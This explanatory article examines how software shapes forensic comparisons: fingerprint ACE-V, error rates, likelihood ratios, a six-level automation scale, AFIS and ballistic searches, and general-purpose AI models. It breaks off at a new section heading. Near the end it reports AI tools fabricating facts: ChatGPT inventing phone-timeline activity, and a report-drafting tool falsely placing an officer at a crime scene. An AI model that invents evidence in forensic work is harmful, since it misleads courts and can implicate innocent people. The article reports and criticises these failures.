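# Algorithmic decision support in forensic science: how far software shapes or replaces examiners' judgements

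## How forensic comparisons are made and where software enters

Algorithmic decision support in forensic science is software that helps examiners judge whether two items came from the same source. One is a trace of unknown origin from a crime, such as a fingerprint on a window frame, a cartridge case on the pavement or skin cells on a steering wheel. The other is a reference sample of known origin, such as a suspect's recorded fingerprints or a bullet that a laboratory fired from a seized gun. Examiners are the specialists who compare the two and report or testify on the result. Outside DNA analysis, they have long made these comparisons mostly by eye.

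Much forensic comparison now involves software. US law enforcement agencies mainly use programs that search fingerprint databases, compare faces or carry out probabilistic genotyping, according to *Forensic Technology*, an assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Probabilistic genotyping measures the strength of DNA evidence, even when a sample contains DNA from several people. Researchers have also written programs that compare fired bullets, handwriting and shoe marks, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025). The guide is a chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, written for US federal judges, who decide whether a jury may hear an expert.

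These programs take over very different shares of the work. A single fingerprint passes nearly all the points at which they can enter.

### One fingerprint, from the scene to the report

A latent print is a fingerprint left by chance on a surface, such as a window frame that a burglar touches. It is usually incomplete, and according to testimony in one US case, a typical latent print is perhaps a fifth of a full fingerprint. Two impressions of the same finger also typically differ, because skin stretches, pressure varies and dirt can look like ridge detail. A technician makes the print visible, for example with superglue vapour and powder, and photographs it. Examiners then work through four stages, known as ACE-V: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification.

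During analysis, the examiner looks at the latent print alone and decides whether it has enough clear detail to be worth comparing. The examiner also marks its features, chiefly the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or divides. Software can mark features automatically or rate the quality of the print. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions (2019–2022)* describes a model that used automatic quality measurements and a few inputs from the user to predict whether a print was usable. The model was about as accurate as examiners who made the same decisions.

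If the police have a suspect, the examiner can compare the latent print directly with that person's recorded prints. If they have none, the examiner uses an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) to search a database, which may cover a few million people for a US state or more than a hundred million for a national agency. The system returns a candidate list of the recorded prints most similar to the latent one. The software therefore determines which prints the examiner will look at, but the examiner still has to decide whether any candidate is the source. GAO lists the analyst's mark-up among the factors that influence the search's accuracy, along with image quality and the number of features.

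During comparison, the examiner places the latent print beside a reference print and looks for corresponding details, such as ridge lengths, the position and type of minutiae, creases, scars and even pores.

During evaluation, the examiner decides whether the same finger made the latent print and the reference print (the same-source proposition) or different fingers did (the different-source proposition). Examiners in US Department of Justice laboratories report one of three conclusions: source identification, source exclusion or inconclusive. No US standard sets how many features must agree. The examiner judges from experience and may attribute an apparent discrepancy to distortion.

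At this stage, a scoring program can calculate how closely the marked features of the two prints correspond. The examiner may see the score before or after forming an opinion. A program's output can also be reported as the conclusion, as already happens with DNA mixtures. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (Swofford and Champod, 2021) sorts these arrangements into six levels, from no algorithm to complete reliance on one.

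In verification, a second examiner repeats the work. Verification is blind when the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, point out that ACE-V does not specify which conclusions need verification or whether it has to be blind.

### Errors, inconclusive results and validation

A false positive is an identification of two prints that came from different fingers, and it can implicate an innocent person. A false negative is an exclusion of two prints that came from the same finger, and it can turn an investigation away from the right person.

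An inconclusive result fits neither category. Two prints either share a source or they don't, but Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) note in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* that no comparable fact settles whether a smudged print had enough detail for a conclusion. The best available standard is what other examiners would have decided.

Error rates depend on whether inconclusive decisions are counted. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, discussed a study in which handwriting examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples from different writers and wrongly attributed the samples to one writer 114 times, a rate of 3.1%. Excluding inconclusive decisions leaves 3,166 and raises the rate to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had not counted inconclusive decisions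 as correct and had also reported the rate that excludes them. The lower rate is the chance of a wrong attribution whenever an examiner compares samples from different writers, and the higher rate is the chance when the examiner reaches a conclusion.

Validation means testing a method on samples of known origin to measure how often it errs and under what conditions. When the method relies mostly on an examiner's judgement, researchers run a black-box study, in which they give examiners pairs of samples whose true source the researchers know and record the answers without studying how the examiners reached them. Agreement between examiners is no substitute for validation, because two people can make the same mistake. Validation results apply only to samples like those tested, so good results on clear prints give a court little evidence of how well the method works on badly smudged ones.

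### The likelihood ratio

Some programs, especially those for DNA, report the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the findings if the same-source proposition is true, divided by their probability if the different-source proposition is true. A ratio of 10,000 means the findings are 10,000 times more probable if the suspect left the trace than if someone else did. A ratio of 1 favours neither proposition, and a ratio below 1 favours the different-source proposition.

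Getting from there to the probability that the suspect is the source takes a starting point, the prior odds, which rest on all the other evidence in the case. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1,001 people could have left a print, the suspect among them, and that nothing else singles anyone out. The prior odds that the suspect left it are 1 to 1,000. If the comparison yields a likelihood ratio of 10,000, then

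posterior odds = (1 / 1,000) × 10,000 = 10

The odds are now 10 to 1 that the suspect is the source, a probability of 10/11, or about 91%.

The same ratio of 10,000 gives a different probability when the prior odds are different. With a million other possible sources, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000 and the posterior odds are 1 to 100, so the probability is about 1%. If the other evidence had already made the odds even, the probability would be 99.99%. The ratio is the same in all three cases, so it cannot be the probability that the suspect is the source. It measures how much the comparison should change the prior odds.

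The prosecutor's fallacy, or fallacy of the transposed conditional, confuses the probability that an innocent person would match the evidence with the probability that a person who matches is innocent. The National Academies guide uses blood type as an example. If 30% of people have type A positive blood, a randomly chosen innocent person has a 30% chance of matching A-positive blood from a crime scene. This does not mean that a suspect who matches has a 30% chance of being innocent, because some 300,000 people in a population of a million match by coincidence. The mistake is harder to notice when the probability of a match is small. A DNA profile shared by one person in a million would still fit about 300 people in a country of 300 million.

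Likelihood ratios also complicate validation because they depend on modelling assumptions. A laboratory can check a measured drug concentration against the true concentration, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to check against, as the statisticians Christopher Steele and David Balding wrote in a passage the guide quotes. Tests on known samples can show how often a program favours the wrong proposition, but not whether a reported ratio of 10,000 should have been 8,000.

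### The criticism of 2009 and the test that followed

The demand for software grew out of doubts about human judgement. In 2004 the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, as the source of a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. DNA tests were also exonerating people convicted partly on faulty forensic evidence. In 2009 the US National Research Council published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. Its main conclusion was that nobody had rigorously shown that any comparison method except nuclear DNA analysis could consistently link a trace to one specific source with a high degree of certainty.

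In its chapter on individual methods, *Descriptions of Some Forensic Science Disciplines*, the National Academies committee attributed part of the weakness to how the techniques arose. Many had grown out of observation and experience, without experiments to test their reliability. The committee objected that fingerprint examiners make subjective assessments throughout and that nobody had good data on how rare particular ridge features are. Without those data, an examiner may see correctly that two prints agree but have no measurement of how often prints from different people would agree as closely, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

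The first large test of fingerprint examiners appeared two years later. Ulery and colleagues, from the research company Noblis and the FBI Laboratory, gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744. The two prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in 224. The team made the different-finger pairs deliberately hard by choosing similar-looking prints from searches of an FBI database covering more than 58 million people.

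Examiners made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of different-source pairs, a rate of 0.1%. The false negative rate was 7.5%, and 85% of the examiners made at least one false negative. No two examiners made the same false positive, which suggests that blind verification would have caught all six. Decisions were unanimous on only 48% of the same-source pairs, and on most of those the examiners agreed that they could not reach an identification or an exclusion.

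The study's figures also give a rough likelihood ratio for an examiner's identification. Examiners identified about 62% of the same-source pairs they compared and about 0.15% of the different-source pairs, so an identification was roughly 420 times more probable when the prints shared a source. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the probability that identified prints share a source is only about 30%, so a very low false positive rate can still leave real doubt when the pool of possible sources is large. The ratio averages over easy and hard prints and rests on six false positives, so it is a poor guide to any single case.

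The participants knew they were taking a test and most had volunteered, both of which could make the measured error rate lower than the rate in casework. Each also worked without the second examiner a laboratory would normally assign to check an identification, which could make the measured rate higher.

### The 2016 report and the call for automation

In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) held that only black-box studies could establish the validity of a method that depends on judgement. Fingerprint comparison met that standard on the basis of two studies, but bitemark, footwear, firearm and microscopic hair comparison did not.

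PCAST passed the method but warned that its false positive rate was substantial and probably higher than jurors expected. It recalculated the 2011 result using only conclusive decisions and got a rate of 0.17%, with an upper confidence bound of 0.33%, or 1 error in 306. The other study, from the Miami-Dade police in 2014, gave a rate of 4.2%, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. Thirty-five of its errors were possibly clerical, and without them the rate would have been 0.7%, but PCAST thought it improper to remove errors after the fact.

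In the longer term, PCAST wanted analyses that an automated system could perform, or that examiners could perform with "little or no judgment", as quoted by Swofford and Champod. It urged the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead in making the analysis of fingerprints, firearms and complex DNA mixtures objective, according to Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds*. PCAST reasoned that human judgement brings more error, bias and variation between examiners than a quantitative measure of similarity does.

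Some evidence from other fields supports that view. Swofford and Champod cite a review of 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violations, in which statistical prediction was on average about 10% more accurate than expert judgement. The support is indirect, since forecasting from a list of case facts is a different task from reading a smudged print. DNA analysis, the usual model of an objective method, also has advantages that fingerprint comparison lacks. Biologists understand how people inherit DNA, and population data show how common each genetic marker is. A fingerprint algorithm needs its own data on how much prints vary.

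Prosecutors and the FBI objected. The National District Attorneys Association argued that methods based on experience do not need validation studies. PCAST replied that none of its critics had named another way to show that such a method works. Swofford and Champod accept the case for algorithms but argue that, in most circumstances, moving hastily from unaided judgement to full automation without a clear roadmap would be "both irresponsible and impractical".

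### The position in 2025

Fingerprint comparison still depends on human judgement. The National Academies guide repeats PCAST's finding that it is valid but subjective, and says examiners have wide discretion at every stage of ACE-V. Department of Justice examiners may no longer claim a zero error rate or say that a print came from one person to the exclusion of all others. They may still report a source identification, although a 2017 review by the American Association for the Advancement of Science found no scientific basis for estimating how many other people might fit a given latent print. The guide also discusses software-generated conclusions separately and says judges are likely to see more of them.

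Quigley-McBride and Blackall doubt that even the qualified endorsement holds. They count only one further black-box study of the same kind since 2016. More fundamentally, they argue that validity belongs to a defined method, and ACE-V specifies the order of steps but not the criteria for any of them. The measured error rates therefore reflect a mix of examiners' individual strategies, and nobody can tell which one a given examiner used in a given case. Software partly solves this problem, because a given version of a program applies the same calculation every time. But when the program uses features that an examiner marked by hand, variation in the marking carries into the calculation.

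## Six levels of software influence, and other ways to classify it

Swofford and Champod wanted their six levels to give laboratories a common vocabulary. They based them on the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering standards body, published in 2014 and the US road safety agency adopted two years later. The driver stays in control at levels 0 to 2, with increasing assistance, before the system takes control at level 3 and relies on the driver less at each level up to 5. Swofford and Champod kept the numbering and the division between levels 2 and 3, with the examiner in place of the driver.

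The scale covers only software that is validated and ready for casework. The level describes how much a conclusion depends on a program, so a program at level 4 is not necessarily more accurate than one at level 1. The same program can be at different levels in two laboratories.

### The scale and its three questions

The level depends on whether the program runs before or after the examiner has made a traditional comparison and formed an opinion. It also depends on how far the reported result relies on the program's output, and on how the laboratory resolves a conflict between that output and the examiner's opinion.

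| Level and name | Examiner's role | Software's role | Who or what settles a conflict | Basis of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No algorithm | Forms the opinion | None | No conflict can arise | Examiner's opinion |
| 1. Algorithm assistance | Forms the opinion | Optional aid, after the opinion | The examiner | Examiner's opinion |
| 2. Algorithm quality control | Forms the opinion | Required check, after the opinion | Written procedures | Examiner's opinion, supported by the software |
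| 3. Algorithm informed evaluation | Forms the opinion with the output in view | Required input, before the opinion | Written procedures | Software output, supported by the examiner |
| 4. Algorithm dominated evaluation | Oversees the procedure | Evaluates the evidence | Written procedures | Software output |
| 5. Algorithm only | None | Evaluates the evidence | No conflict can arise | Software output |

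Swofford and Champod's levels do not cover how the laboratory words its result, which they treat as a separate debate. A report at any level could give a number or a verbal conclusion.

### One latent print at every level

Suppose a burglar leaves part of a thumbprint on the lid of a cash box. The police have a suspect, and an examiner who compares the prints by eye would conclude that the suspect's thumb made the mark. The laboratory also has a program that scores the similarity of two prints from 0 to 100, and it gives this pair 62. Where the laboratory's procedures use the score, an identification needs at least 70.

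At level 0 nobody runs the program. The laboratory reports an identification, which rests entirely on the examiner's judgement.

At level 1, the examiner may run the program after reaching an opinion, but doesn't have to. An examiner who sees the score of 62 might ask a colleague for a second opinion, but can also disregard it. The report still rests on the examiner's judgement and does not include the score. Swofford and Champod acknowledge that nothing stops examiners from wrongly dismissing a result that contradicts their opinion.

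At level 2 the examiner must run the program after forming an opinion, and the result of 62 puts the identification on hold. The laboratory's written procedure might then require a second examiner to look at the prints, or require the result to be reported as inconclusive. If the laboratory does eventually report an identification, it rests on an examiner's opinion that has been through a compulsory check.

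At level 3 the examiner sees the score of 62 before forming an opinion, and weighs it together with details the program doesn't use, such as a crease across the thumb. The low score may keep the examiner from making an identification. If the examiner makes one anyway, the conflict again has to be resolved under the written procedure. The report is based on both the score and the examiner's judgement.

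At level 4 the examiner decides whether the program suits a print of this quality and makes sure that staff apply it correctly, but forms no opinion about who left the print. The report gives the program's result, which falls short of an identification, and the crease plays no part.

At level 5, the software takes in the image, makes the comparison and issues the report. Nobody checks whether, for example, a smeared print on a metal lid resembles the prints the laboratory used to validate the program.

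The same two prints with the same score lead to an identification of the suspect at level 0, very probably at level 1, and not at levels 4 and 5. At levels 2 and 3, the outcome depends on a procedure that the scale requires but does not specify.

### What changes between levels 2 and 3

Swofford and Champod call level 3 a key transition point between human and algorithm, but the rule for reporting an identification hardly changes from level 2. At level 2 the program's output has to support the examiner's opinion, and at level 3 these roles are reversed. At both levels the two have to agree, and the laboratory's procedures deal with any conflict.

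Levels 2 and 3 differ mainly in when the examiner learns the program's score. At level 2, the examiner forms an opinion first, so the score is a separate check on it. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence that both are right if the examiner already knows the score, as at level 3.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose the program wrongly passes 1 in 50 pairs of prints from different fingers, and an examiner working without the score wrongly identifies 1 in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 pair in 50,000. Now suppose seeing a passing score makes the examiner more willing to identify, raising the examiner's error rate to 1 in 100 among the pairs the program wrongly passes. The combined rate becomes 1 in 5,000, ten times higher, though the program's own error rate is unchanged. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent even at level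 2, because two very similar prints from different sources (a close non-match) can mislead a person and a program for the same reason.

Level 3, however, has the advantage that the examiner can use the measurement while thinking about the print. At level 2, the examiner sees it after forming an opinion, so it can only support or obstruct that opinion. Which level leads to fewer errors is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between programs.

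Swofford and Champod are less clear about the basis for a level 3 conclusion, and their descriptions of it are inconsistent. Their table lists the basis as algorithm output with human support, and they say that algorithms are the predominant basis from level 3 upwards. But their fuller description treats the output as one of many factors behind an expert opinion, and when they recommend levels 2 and 3, they describe the algorithms at both as merely supplemental.

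The difficulty matters because it affects a simpler distinction, between software that informs and software that decides. Software informs when the examiner may weigh its output but the conclusion still rests on the examiner's opinion. It decides when the reported conclusion rests on its output. Software at levels 0 to 2 informs, and software at levels 4 and 5 decides. Level 3 could fall on either side, depending on the laboratory's procedure for conflicts. If an examiner with good reasons can report an identification despite a score of 62, the software informs. If that score rules out an identification whatever the examiner thinks, the software has a veto and decides for prints below the threshold. The same is true of a strict threshold at level 2.

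### Sole and supplemental basis

Some laboratories have little choice of level. Swofford and Champod distinguish evidence for which an algorithm is the sole basis of the information from evidence for which it is supplemental. Their example of a sole basis is probabilistic genotyping, since people would struggle to interpret the DNA data unaided. Levels 1 and 2 have little application when there is no independent human opinion to check, so a court can either rely on the program or do without the information.

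Fingerprint examiners can usually reach an opinion unaided, so they can use a program's measurement to support their own judgement. Swofford and Champod are most interested in this use.

Software could be the sole basis for a conclusion in some fingerprint cases, as well as in DNA cases. Swofford and Champod mention that an algorithm could extract information from prints that examiners normally set aside as having no value, and for those prints the program would be the only source of evidence. The same software could therefore be supplemental in one case and the sole basis in another, even within one fingerprint laboratory.

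### Starting at level 1

Swofford and Champod advise a laboratory to choose a target level, begin at level 1 with a short pilot and climb one level at a time. Before it begins, they want the program validated and tested again under the laboratory's own conditions, public protocols that cover disagreements, and staff who understand probability and have shown they can use the program. They also want continued monitoring.

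For fingerprints, Swofford and Champod suggest aiming for level 2 or 3. They think level 4 is technically possible, but available programs do not account for every feature that examiners use. Level 5 might suit clean prints recorded from known fingers, but not the partial and degraded prints found at crime scenes. Levels 2 and 3 would give courts some measured support for an examiner's testimony and would require less retraining than the higher levels. Examiners would also keep their own opinions, which makes them more likely to accept the software. Swofford and Champod expect fewer legal challenges too.

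They write that, on scientific grounds alone, examiners should move swiftly to the higher levels, where conclusions would be more consistent. They recommend moving up more slowly because they expect resistance. In experiments by the behavioural scientist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. People were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Their adjustments often made the forecasts worse, but Dietvorst and colleagues thought this could be worth accepting if people would otherwise ignore the algorithm altogether.

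The participants in the adjustment experiments were not experts, and the other evidence for a gradual approach comes from medicine and surveys about self-driving cars. An important difference in forensic work is that examiners seldom learn for certain who left a print, whereas drivers soon find out when a car takes a bend badly. During a level 1 pilot, examiners may therefore come to trust a program because its results usually match their own. Such agreement does not show that either is accurate, and only validation can supply the missing feedback.

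### Other ways to divide the work

An older classification, proposed in 2010 by the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin, distinguishes three modes of cooperation between people and technology by what the technology contributes. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) summarises them. In the first, people offload work they could do themselves, as when they use a calculator to save time. The second is a partnership in which person and machine each do something the other cannot, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis from an X-ray. In the third, the machine has the main role, as in a breath test for alcohol, where the instrument produces the result with little human intervention.

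These modes do not correspond to the six levels. A search through tens of millions of fingerprints counts as a partnership, since no person could do it, yet Swofford and Champod place such searches at level 0. Scoring programs at levels 2 and 3 are plausibly partnerships too. The modes show whether the work could be done without the machine, but not whether the examiner's judgement or the software's result prevails when the two differ, which a defendant would want to know about the print on the cash box.

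Kaye, a law professor, draws a similar three-way distinction in *Expert Systems and Cognitive Bias*, concluding that automated systems can "supplement, guide, or replace" human analysis. One of his examples does not fit neatly into any of the six levels. At Canada's police laboratories, two scientists would normally examine the data from each fire-debris sample in an arson case. Researchers at the University of Alberta developed a program to run after the first scientist had reached a result, so that the second would be needed only if the program's result differed. The program's timing matches level 2, and the first scientist's opinion still underlies the conclusion. But when the two results agree, the software replaces the second scientist's check.

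A scheme from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, handles such cases better. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper's premise is that automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work, so the right amount of automation depends partly on its effects on human performance, including complacency and loss of skill.

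In fingerprint work, acquiring information includes finding a print to compare with the latent print. Analysis includes marking features and measuring how well the two prints agree. The decision is the conclusion about the latent print's source, and the action is the written report. The next table shows how the four functions apply to some possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Finding a print to compare | Measuring agreement | Reaching a conclusion | Writing the report | Level on the 2021 scale |
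|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police name a suspect; no software | People | Examiner | Examiner | Examiner | 0 |
| Database search, then comparison by eye | Mostly software | Examiner | Examiner | Examiner | 0 |
| Comparison by eye, then a required score | People | Examiner, then software | Examiner, within written rules | Examiner | 2 |
| Comparison by eye; AI drafts the report | People | Examiner | Examiner | Mostly software | 0 |

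Three of the four arrangements are at level 0, though software has no part in one of them and a large part in the other two. Four grades give more detail than one number, but they are harder to remember or to explain to a jury.

### Where a single number misleads

Swofford and Champod can defend putting database searches at level 0 because their scale concerns the evaluation of evidence, and after an AFIS search the examiner still evaluates the prints by eye. But the search also changes how difficult that evaluation is, because it picks out the most similar prints among millions rather than candidates at random. Dror and Wertheim connect this with the misidentification after the Madrid bombing, in which the power of the search had brought together two remarkably similar prints. An examiner may need to demand more agreement between prints when the candidate comes from a huge database than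 when the police found the suspect by other means.

The list can also affect how examiners assess the candidates on it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes automation bias as technology usurping an examiner's judgement instead of supplementing it, and cites an experiment in which the order of an AFIS list influenced fingerprint examiners. Software can therefore bias a conclusion even when it has no formal part in reaching it.

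The same gap appears in forensic genetic genealogy, which identifies an unknown person through the DNA of relatives. *Artificial intelligence enables scale, consistency, and rigor in forensic identity inference* describes AI systems in this field as organising information and prioritising lines of investigation, while human experts still make the identifications. Read literally, the 2021 scale puts these systems at level 0, even if their priorities determine which branch of a family investigators examine first.

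A second problem is that the scale ties timing to authority. At higher levels, the software runs earlier and its output carries more weight. But a laboratory could show examiners a score at the outset and leave them free to ignore it, which combines the timing of level 3 with the discretion of level 1. The scale has no level for this arrangement, yet it is easy to adopt by accident because it needs no written rule, only someone opening the program early. It also exposes the examiner to the score without any formal control over what happens next.

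Finally, the levels describe what a procedure requires, which may differ from what examiners do. In *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, Osborne, a researcher at New Zealand's public forensic institute, warns that a scientist may approve an AI output without fully understanding it, so that oversight becomes symbolic. An examiner at level 3 who accepts every score is in practice working at level 4, but isn't expected to know the program in depth as a level 4 examiner is. An examiner who disregards every score is effectively working at level 0. At level 2, the examiner must form an opinion before seeing the output, and a laboratory can show that this happened only if it records the opinion first and logs any later change.

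Recent proposals rely less on grading. Osborne proposes asking what each tool does, who uses it, what data it relies on and which decisions its output might influence. In *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Forensic Science*, Stacey, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that existing AI guidelines agreed on principles but lacked the detail an organisation needs to apply them. Their framework consists of a questionnaire, a guidelines document and a register of projects, and they apply it to Lumi Drug Scan, a system that detects illicit drugs in real time. Osborne recommends the framework, though she works at the institute that developed it. A questionnaire can cover tools that the six levels leave out, such as a database search or a drafting tool. The scale's main attraction remains that it gives a court or a defendant a short statement of how far a conclusion depended on software,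 which a questionnaire does not provide.

### General-purpose AI models

The 2021 scale suits programs with one defined task, such as scoring a pair of prints. A general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude accepts images and text and can attempt almost any part of the work. Osborne lists possible uses including summarising case information, sorting exhibits, comparing patterns, interpreting data and drafting reports. Much of the literature on AI in forensic science still concerns digital evidence, according to *Generative artificial intelligence in forensic science education*, but applications are spreading to fingerprints and DNA.

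Pyakurel and Murshed (2026), in *SLAPBench*, tested five such models on fingerprint comparison, using flat scans of four fingers of one hand in 176 same-person pairs and 7,656 different-person pairs. When asked only whether two images belonged to the same person, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted nearly all the same-person pairs but also 20.2% of the different-person pairs. Its "yes" therefore had a likelihood ratio of roughly 5, compared with about 420 for examiners' identifications in the 2011 test, which used harder material.

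The wording of the prompt strongly affected the results. When Pyakurel and Murshed added a sentence explaining that captures of the same finger vary slightly while its ridge pattern persists, Claude's false acceptance rate rose from 20.2% to 50.9%. With the same addition, the other four models accepted almost every pair. A laboratory that validated a model with one prompt would therefore know little about how it performs with another.

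The models did better when Pyakurel and Murshed asked for a similarity score from 0 to 100. Claude gave a randomly chosen same-person pair a higher score than a randomly chosen different-person pair about 95% of the time. With a threshold strict enough to accept only 1 in 1,000 different-person pairs, it recognised 57% of the same-person pairs. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, separated the two groups perfectly, but Pyakurel and Murshed distrust that result. The database held only one capture of each hand, so every same-person pair was the same capture at two resolutions, and the model may have been detecting duplicate images.

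That flaw probably made the same-person pairs too easy for all the models. But the researchers also shrank each four-finger image to 448 by 448 pixels, which removes much of the fine ridge detail that an examiner would use. The tests date from June 2026, so they do not measure later models, and they included no latent prints. They do show that a fluent answer about two fingerprints is not evidence of a reliable comparison. An examiner who consulted such a model after forming an opinion would be following the level 1 routine, but without the validation that Swofford and Champod require before placing a program on the scale.

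Other proposals use AI to extract information that examiners do not normally read from a print. *Integrating AI Systems in Criminal Justice* (2025), a thought experiment by a fingerprint examiner, imagines specialised networks that infer a person's sex, height range and likely ethnic group from a partial print. The networks use this profile to narrow 10,000 police photographs to ten, and the examiner then audits the output. This division of roles resembles level 4 (software as sole basis), but the output is a lead for investigators, not a conclusion about source. The article also cites a pilot in which experts reviewed how ChatGPT-4, Claude and Gemini described 30 crime-scene photographs. The models observed scenes fairly well but had difficulty identifying complex evidence, which suggests using them for quick sorting rather than final analysis.

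Practitioners in digital forensics make a similar distinction. Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) consider AI useful for generating leads, classifying documents and emails, and helping to write code, but say it should not drive judgements such as whether an image or video depicts a child. In *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators*, Sudhakaran and Kshetri (2026) use a coarser version of the same scale, dividing investigations into AI-assisted, hybrid and AI-driven. They favour the hybrid. In their trials, ChatGPT flagged harmless computer processes as malicious and invented activity to fill gaps in a phone's timeline. They tested only 20 cases and used very basic prompts, so the trials are weak evidence of what a well-equipped AI system could do.

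None of these works reports a laboratory that relies on a general-purpose model to compare prints in casework. Drafting text is easier to adopt, and police forces already have tools for it. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes a 2024 memo from prosecutors in Seattle about a police report in which the drafting tool Draft One falsely placed an officer at a crime scene. Early research cited by CJTTEC, a US centre that evaluates criminal justice technology, also leaves it unclear whether report-writing software delivers the promised time savings in practice.

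A forensic laboratory that used a similar tool would remain at level 0 as long as its examiners made the comparisons themselves. But the tool's draft could report an inconclusive result as an exclusion, or omit the limits of a method, and the court would read that error unless the examiner caught it. Osborne therefore treats a tool that shapes the wording of an expert opinion as a greater risk than one that summarises administrative letters, even if the same model does both.

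## Search software that chooses what the examiner compares

Police forces were running AFIS searches decades before general-purpose AI models appeared. These searches count as level 0 on Swofford and Champod's scale, yet they cut a database of millions of people down to perhaps 20 candidates, and the examiner never sees the rest. The software also usually lists the candidates in an order that shows which one it scored highest.

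### From a latent print to a candidate list

An examiner first decides whether a latent print is worth searching. In 2018, examiners at Houston's forensic laboratory checked whether each print had enough usable detail for an AFIS search, according to CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics.

The examiner or the software then marks the minutiae, noting each one's position and the direction of its ridge. Other useful features are the general pattern (loop, whorl or arch), its centre, and any delta, a roughly triangular point where ridges diverge. The software encodes these features as a template, a numerical record of a few kilobytes. Every recorded print in the database already has one.

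Next, the program scores the latent print's template against those in the database. Because the latent print may be rotated, shifted or stretched, a common method compares small groups of minutiae, since the distances and angles between neighbours change little when the whole print turns. If two minutiae in the latent print lie twelve ridges apart, the program looks for a similar pair in the recorded print. It then checks whether other pairs fit the same rotation and shift, and the score rises as more of them do. Newer programs also compare patterns that a neural network has learned from fingerprint images.

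The program sorts the recorded prints by score and returns the highest-scoring ones, typically 10 or 20. The examiner then compares these candidates with the latent print. Some agencies let examiners stop once they have made an identification, as Dror and Wertheim note, so they may never compare the candidates lower on the list.

Marking features by hand used to be a large part of the examiner's contribution to the search, but it now matters much less. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests search programs on latent prints, including some whose features FBI examiners have marked. NIST's *ELFT Report Card* (2026) reports that on 285 such prints, one leading program failed to rank the right finger first in 0.7% of searches when it had only the image. Adding the examiners' marks made no difference, and with the marks alone the program failed in 21% of searches. For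 prints like these, the software searches more accurately from the image than from an examiner's marks, so the examiner's judgement enters mainly after the software produces its list of candidates.

### How often the search finds the right print

NIST runs each search against about 1.6 million people, most with around twenty finger images on file, and adds one record from the true source. The program returns 100 candidates. NIST's *Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT)* (2026) describes two ways to count a miss. The first uses only rank, for example counting a miss when the right print does not come first. The second applies a threshold, a minimum score below which the program returns no candidates.

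In July 2026 the most accurate of 22 programs came from the Slovak company Innovatrics. NIST's *Innovatrics IEngine Matcher* (2026) reports that the program ranked the correct finger first for 99.3% of the 285 FBI prints. Its results varied more on larger and harder collections.

| Latent prints searched | Number of prints | Right source not ranked first | Right source not in the top 100 | Right source missed with a strict threshold |
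|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, solved cases | 516 | 1.7% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| US Defense Department operations | 5,257 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Fingerprint-capture contest | 2,272 | 25.1% | 21.5% | 31.7% |

The strict threshold in the last column is the score at which only 1% of searches return anyone when the true source is absent from the database.

Results on the FBI collection overstate the software's accuracy, because a print could enter the collection only after examiners had found and confirmed its source. The contest prints did not have to meet that condition. Certified examiners had judged them suitable for an automated search, but the program still failed to rank the right person first for one in four of them. A laboratory's hit rate will depend heavily on which collection its casework resembles.

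Long candidate lists also recover few additional sources. When the source of a contest print did not come first, it appeared elsewhere in the top 100 only about one time in seven. For the rest of these prints, an examiner who worked through the other 99 candidates would be making comparisons only with the wrong people.

More accurate searches can also take much longer. The winning program took an average of 3 hours and 21 minutes per search, and the fastest took 2 minutes, both on a single processor core. NIST tests the algorithms rather than the systems that police use, which have many processors but may also have far larger databases.

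### Ballistic image databases

Firearm evidence has a similar search. The US National Integrated Ballistic Information Network (NIBIN), run by the federal firearms bureau ATF, holds images of fired cartridge cases from crime scenes and from test shots with seized guns. A gun's firing pin and breech leave marks on each case. A technician captures images of these marks. The software then scores them against stored images, often only those from one region, and returns a ranked list.

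A technician or examiner then reviews the most promising images on screen. If two look alike, investigators get a lead, an unconfirmed link between two shootings or between a gun and a shooting. The lead becomes a confirmed hit only after a firearms examiner compares the cartridge cases themselves under a microscope, which may never happen if the investigation makes no progress.

Because of this separation, the software's output is treated only as a lead. A wrong lead can still send detectives after the wrong person, but a court should hear that two items share a source only after the microscope comparison. In an AFIS search, by contrast, the examiner who works through the list often makes the identification that goes into the report.

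### Testing the effect of rank

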